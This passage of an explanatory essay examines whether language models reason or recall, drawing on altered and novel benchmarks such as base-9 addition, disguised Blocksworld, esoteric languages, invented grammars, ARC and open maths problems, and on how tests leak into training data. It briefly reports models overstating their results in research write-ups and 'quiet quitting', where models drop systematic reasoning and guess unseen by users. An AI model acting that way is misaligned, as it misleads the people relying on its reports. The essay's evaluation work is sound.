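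In standard logic, denying "if P, then Q" means asserting that P is true and Q is false. So the new version implies that all humans are mammals, but it also implies that something exists that isn't an animal. The two versions are therefore not equivalent, though the example was meant to show that they were. The extra information is harmless in most problems, but the example shows how easily a careful check can miss a mistake. For rules on bit strings, a computer can compare the two versions on every short input.

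### When the problem is too odd

Another objection is that an invented problem may be so strange that the result has no bearing on real ones. Tian Ye and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial maths problems to find out how it solved them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this objection to their study in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), arguing that the problems hardly resembled real ones.

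The sentences were mostly nonsense about things like the number of backpacks in a film studio, and all followed the same template. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so 17 + 13 was 7. Davis noted that under this arithmetic, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. Ye and colleagues had described their problems as highly diverse because the hardest set had at least 90 trillion possible solution templates. Davis replied that this was a small number for problems with 21 steps, and that real word problems vary far more in language and content.

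Davis anticipated the reply that the study was meant to be artificial, just as physicists study idealised systems before real ones. Davis argued that equations modulo 23 would then have served the same purpose as word problems, without suggesting that the results applied to school maths.

This is a strong criticism of how Ye and colleagues described their results. It applies less to rule B, which isn't presented as being about cookies or anything else in the world. Parity is arithmetic modulo 2, so a rule about bits is a natural comparison. But a good score on rule B would be weak evidence of whether a model can write payroll software. Davis's point about variety also applies, since a generator may produce trillions of rules that are all minor variations on one idea.

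An evaluator can alter problems in ways a programmer might encounter in ordinary work. MaxxBench, a test from 2026, takes 89 existing software tasks and makes small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as requiring lowercase filenames, then updates the solutions and tests to match. But most of each task remains familiar, so success doesn't show that the model could manage without that familiarity.

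### How a new test becomes familiar

A new problem stays new only until its solution reaches the training data. Once an evaluator publishes a test, other people copy it into code collections, discuss it on forums and post solutions. Model developers then collect this material with other web text for training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which are language models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. When given one of the short Python problems in HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then continued with the next four problems in order, including their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. In all, it reproduced 96 percent of the problems and solutions in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent, so models can memorize the same famous test to different extents.

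Hidden test inputs can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions omit the pitch range allowed for each voice, but the hidden tests check it. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the tests use.

A test can become familiar even if none of its problems leak. Developers may write thousands of similar problems and train models on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing", to distinguish it from training on the test itself. Sharma and Chopra argued that nobody had a commercial reason to train models on languages such as Brainfuck. A well-known benchmark gives developers such a reason, and Sharma and Chopra have published all their problems and test cases.

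Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the program that generates the problems, so that evaluators can produce new ones for each test. This protects individual problems much longer than a fixed list would. But developers can also run the program, and a new variant of rule B will be familiar to a model trained on a million others. The evaluator can delay this by publishing the general method and keeping some types of rule private until after the test.

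However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered the impossible river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study because they could examine the problems. A reasonable compromise is to use new rules once, then publish them with the prompts and the models' answers, and write new rules for the next test. Others can then check the results, although the old rules are no longer safe to use on models trained after publication.

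## How do models do on altered and new problems?

Language models in 2023 did far worse on altered problems than on the familiar originals. The best recent models lose little accuracy when someone changes the rules of a short problem, and in 2026 models helped settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. But weaker models still lose a lot of accuracy, and strong ones still make many mistakes on long, unfamiliar problems.

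A model's accuracy can drop because it lacks knowledge, misapplies the right rule, or reverts to the familiar one. A model that doesn't know a programming language may write programs that won't start. A model that misapplies the right rule makes more mistakes as the problem gets longer. A model that reverts gives the answer that would have been right before the change, such as the parity of a string when the prompt describes rule B. Different causes can produce the same wrong answer, so the pattern across many problems is better evidence of the cause than any single mistake.

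### Adding in base 9

In 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. One task was to add two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 14 + 25 makes 40 instead of 39. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this task when it could write out its steps, next to its accuracy on the comprehension check, which asked only for the next number.

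| Base | Addition | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 usually knew what base 9 meant, so missing knowledge can explain only a small part of the gap. Familiarity explains more of it. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. It also had trouble carrying out the arithmetic. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 14.6 percent in base 9 but only to 83.4 percent in base 10.

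Worked examples closed much of the gap. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4 got 88.4 percent of the two-digit sums in base 9 right. It evidently had most of what it needed to add in base 9, but often didn't do so when given only an instruction.

The results for ThonPy, the imaginary version of Python that counts from 1, are more relevant to whether a correct program shows understanding. GPT-4 predicted the output of programs with 73.5 percent accuracy in Python and 24.8 percent in ThonPy. When it wrote programs for the 164 HumanEval problems, its accuracy fell less, from 87.4 percent in Python to 68.2 percent in ThonPy.

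The second drop looks smaller partly because many programs never use a position number. A parity function that loops over the characters, for instance, is the same in both languages. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 53 problems for which the ordinary solution fails in ThonPy. On those, GPT-4 went from 82.5 to 40.5 percent. Their figures imply that it also lost about 8 points on the other 111 problems, where the usual Python program would have passed. So reverting to ordinary Python can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 must sometimes have made changes that weren't needed, or made them badly.

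Wu and colleagues think a model can reason and recite at the same time, in varying proportions. In their tests, models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones, and most scores on the altered tasks were better than guessing.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle with its ordinary words replaced. For about two years, language models' poor results on it were among the best evidence that they couldn't plan.

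Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of them in ordinary words. No older model solved even 5 percent when strange words replaced the ordinary ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 what each strange word stood for, it still solved only 10 percent, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary problems, which suggests that the strange words were not the only obstacle.

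Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers:

| Version | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% |
| Random strings instead of words | 37.3% |

Valmeekam and colleagues added the random strings in case the older disguise had leaked into the training data. The lower score is consistent with a leak but doesn't confirm one, because they also changed the prompt format. Still, o1-preview solved 224 problems in the new disguise, which is hard to explain by stored solutions.

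It was still unreliable at execution. It solved 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems in ordinary words, which needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

### An author who changed the odds

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024) cited obfuscated Blocksworld as the strongest sign that bigger models might not fix the problem. The author was more undecided than sceptical, and gave probabilities for several predictions. After o1-preview came out, the author revised them in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). Three of the predictions concern ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

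| Prediction | June 2024 | After o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep getting better at Blocksworld and ARC as they grow | 75% | 100% |
| Models on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation, with tools, reaches 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% |
| The current design, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

All three pieces of evidence the author had relied on had weakened. Models had improved on Blocksworld and ARC, and the study of trip planning turned out to be full of errors. The author conceded that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because o1-preview used much more computation per answer than earlier models. But this mattered little to whether such models could reason about new problems at all.

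One commenter objected that success on toy problems doesn't show that a model can handle real-world problems. This is a reasonable objection to the last row of the table, but it doesn't support the earlier argument from Blocksworld, which was also about a toy problem.

### Planning since then

Later evidence supports the revision. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models received formal descriptions of the tasks and had no tools, and software checked every plan. In the disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

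| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, but it reasoned for longer on the disguised ones. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original problem. It identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone, much as a programmer might recognise parity in a puzzle about lamps. It could then retrieve a known strategy, such as putting every block on the table before building the new stacks.

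This retrieval doesn't seem to have affected the scores much. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If the model had relied on recall to solve the disguised tasks, its score should have fallen more in the second group. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty, but it supports the conclusion of Corrêa and colleagues that recall can't account for most of the model's success.

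Names still matter a lot to some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms that describe a Blocksworld state, which left the shortest plans unchanged. The success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5 percent with the usual names to 40 percent when all of them were new. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or that the rules didn't allow at that point. These errors suggest that the model had trouble with the new vocabulary, since the planning itself was no harder.

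### Programs under changed rules

Blocksworld with random names has no wrong rule to fall back on. PLSemanticsBench, the benchmark of Thimmaiah and colleagues, does, because one version swaps the meanings of familiar operators, while another only replaces them with new symbols. The model has to give the final value of every variable. These are the results of five of the 11 models on short programs that people had written:

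| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 89% | 59% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The large gap between the last two columns suggests that the weaker models revert to the symbols' usual meanings. A model has to look up the rule for an unknown symbol, but when it sees a plus sign it may just add. A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because nearly all the models could match the formal rules with descriptions in plain English. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step helped them a great deal with the usual meanings but not at all with the swapped ones.

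The way the rules were written also mattered. Thimmaiah and colleagues used two formal notations, and QwQ scored 7 percent on the swapped programs with the more detailed one and 71 percent with the other. So a model may revert when a rule is written one way but follow the same rule when it is written another way.

Longer programs caused a different kind of failure, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made many execution mistakes even under the usual rules. On computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69 percent with the usual meanings, and changing the rules lowered that to 47 percent with new symbols and 39 percent with swapped ones.

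The hardest task, even for the short programs, was to list every rule applied and every intermediate state. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32 percent of these lists right with the usual meanings and 35 percent with the swapped ones. Reverting to the usual meanings played no visible part in the errors here, and the difficulty was completing a long list without a mistake. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are little guide to what the strongest models can do now.

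### Unfamiliar languages

*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses 92 tasks from five programming games with unusual instruction sets. One of the games, SIC-1, has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. Even addition takes more than one step. To add a to b, a program can subtract a from a cell that holds 0, which leaves −a, and then subtract −a from b.

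The prompt explained each instruction set but contained no solved tasks. After a failure, the model received an error message or the incorrect output and could try again, up to a total of five attempts. The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 tasks on the first attempt and 56 within five. Together, the models solved about 10 percent of their tasks on the first attempt and 21 percent within five.

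About three-quarters of the first attempts failed because the program wasn't valid in the game's language. The models seem not to have known the syntax well, and the gains from error messages suggest that they could learn some of it along the way. But answers were also limited to 4,096 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length may have run out of tokens before finishing its program, and the software could have counted the unfinished program as invalid code.

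No model solved any task in BOX-256, a game about drawing patterns. Pola and colleagues tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so this result doesn't show that the tasks are out of reach for AI in general. They chose these models so that other researchers could train them further and study their internal workings.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra gave leading models the documentation for a rare language and asked for a program. The best result was 11.2 percent, or 9 of 80 problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98, a language in which the program is a grid and execution can move in any direction. It had up to five attempts and received the output of each. All the problems that any model solved were among the 20 easiest.

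GPT-5.4's errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, and many ran but gave the wrong output. It often had a suitable method but made a mistake when turning it into code, such as moving one cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, which are rarer still, between 70 and 100 percent of its programs failed before they could run. Some of the Whitespace programs contained visible characters, which aren't part of that language's syntax. In the first two languages, the model mainly failed to carry out its plan correctly. In the other three, it mainly lacked knowledge of the language, and perhaps sometimes fell back on the habits of ordinary code.

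Three solved examples in the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Examples seem to help more when a new language resembles a known one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

The models could do better than these low scores. GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck in this test, but it solved 29 when it worked as an agent that could run code but still had to write the Brainfuck itself. Much of the original gap therefore came from having to write a correct program in an unfamiliar language with almost no chance to experiment.

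### Invented grammars

A grammar can define a set of strings by rules for building them. This one builds every string with an even number of 1s, starting from E:

```
E -> 0 E
E -> 1 O
O -> 0 O
O -> 1 E
E -> (nothing)
```

To build 11, for example, E becomes 1 O, then 1 1 E, and then 11. Checking a string against this grammar is easy because only one rule fits each bit. In other grammars, several rules may fit, and the solver has to try different combinations.

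*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 200 randomly generated grammars of this harder kind. Each prompt contained a grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and the model had to say whether the grammar could produce the string. With standard methods, the work grows with the size of the grammar and with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times as much work.

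Most of the eight models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell almost to the level of guessing with the larger grammars. The models were given the rules and usually understood the task, and a random grammar has no familiar version to revert to, so the drop came mostly from mistakes in applying the rules.

Besides making slips, the models stopped increasing the length of their reasoning as the problems got harder, and in some cases shortened it. They stopped using a systematic method and guessed from superficial features of the string. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only the final answer can't tell this has happened. In such cases, a wrong answer shows that the model didn't carry out the method, but not whether it could have with more effort.

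The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were new. The results describe the models of that time, and OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations since.

### ARC and the conditions of a test

François Chollet, a software engineer, introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 9 percent on the public puzzles and o1-preview scored 21.2 percent. Later versions of ARC are harder, so scores on them aren't comparable with these.

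A July 2026 result shows how much an ARC score can depend on the software around the model. In an interactive version of ARC, the solver takes a series of actions and must learn from their results. The official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped the oldest actions too. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the model's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when testers kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

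A large part of the original gap therefore arose because the model lost its notes. A person solving a puzzle would also do badly if someone kept taking away their scratch paper. The remaining gap is harder to classify. The model has to discover the rules itself, so it may fail because it never found the right rule or because it found the rule but applied it badly. Newer models may already have passed the higher score.

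### Problems that nobody had solved

For any invented problem, a sceptic can suspect that the training data contained a similar one. An open research problem is a stronger test, because there was no finished solution for the model to recite or retrieve.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y).

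The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some map of the same kind undoes the original. One map with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute this, because no map can undo it.

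The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Blind luck therefore explains the result as poorly as memory does. Anyone with algebra software can repeat the verification, so it doesn't require trusting the model.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

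Recall can still contribute a lot to such results. In 1982, Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that the Jacobian conjecture is true in general if it is true for maps of degree three in every dimension. In 1994, Sergey Pinchuk found a counterexample to a related conjecture about real numbers. A model trained on the mathematical literature has probably stored both results, along with many techniques and failed attempts, and may contain more of this material than any one mathematician knows.

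But knowing the techniques is not the same as having the solution, since mathematicians had the same literature for decades and didn't find this counterexample. Using known techniques to solve a problem with no stored solution is synthesis, and human mathematicians work in much the same way. These results can't show how the model would do in a field with no literature to draw on.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues applied a Gemini system to 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems. According to Sharma and Chopra's summary of the study, the system dealt with 13 of them. For 8 of those, it identified solutions that were already in the literature, and the other 5 solutions seemed to be new. Anyone who uses open problems to test for recall therefore has to search the literature first.

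### Reinventing a training method

Models did much worse on a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

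Two newer models already knew of the method, and they did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Knowing the method probably helped, but the newer models may also have been better at research. Their failure to match the human result shows that knowing about a method isn't enough to make it work. Similarly, a model can state the parity rule and still misjudge 11000.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar experiment with several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The best runs combined components that resembled published techniques. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

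### Why a model can do both

Models can help to settle a famous conjecture yet fail to reinvent a training method, partly because the two tasks give very different feedback. A computer can check almost at once whether a proposed counterexample is right. A training method has to be tested in experiments that cost money, and a small improvement may be due to chance. A model that produces many ideas and can reliably discard the bad ones will do better at finding counterexamples than at inventing training methods.

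Selection also affects the comparison. The mathematical results became news because they succeeded, whereas Epoch AI chose its target before the models started. If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving any given open problem and people try it on 1,000 of them, it will solve about 20, some of which may be famous. The same model has a 98 percent chance of failing on a single problem chosen in advance.

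The human training method was also selected for its success. Many researchers try to improve how models are trained, and most of their ideas don't become the standard others have to match. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The 15 percent and 2 percent figures therefore compare models with a successful method rather than with the average human attempt.

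Recall is also unusually useful in mathematics, because its techniques are written down in full and a theorem from 1982 is still true. AI research depends more on practical knowledge that may never be published, such as which settings make a training run unstable. A model can therefore combine known techniques into a new proof and still lack the practical knowledge to judge an experiment.

Two more tests could separate knowledge from general ability in Epoch AI's comparison. Testers could describe the human method to the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. If those models then caught up, they had lacked knowledge of the method. Testers could also give the newer models a different target that appeared after their training cutoffs. If the newer models still did better, they had become better at research.
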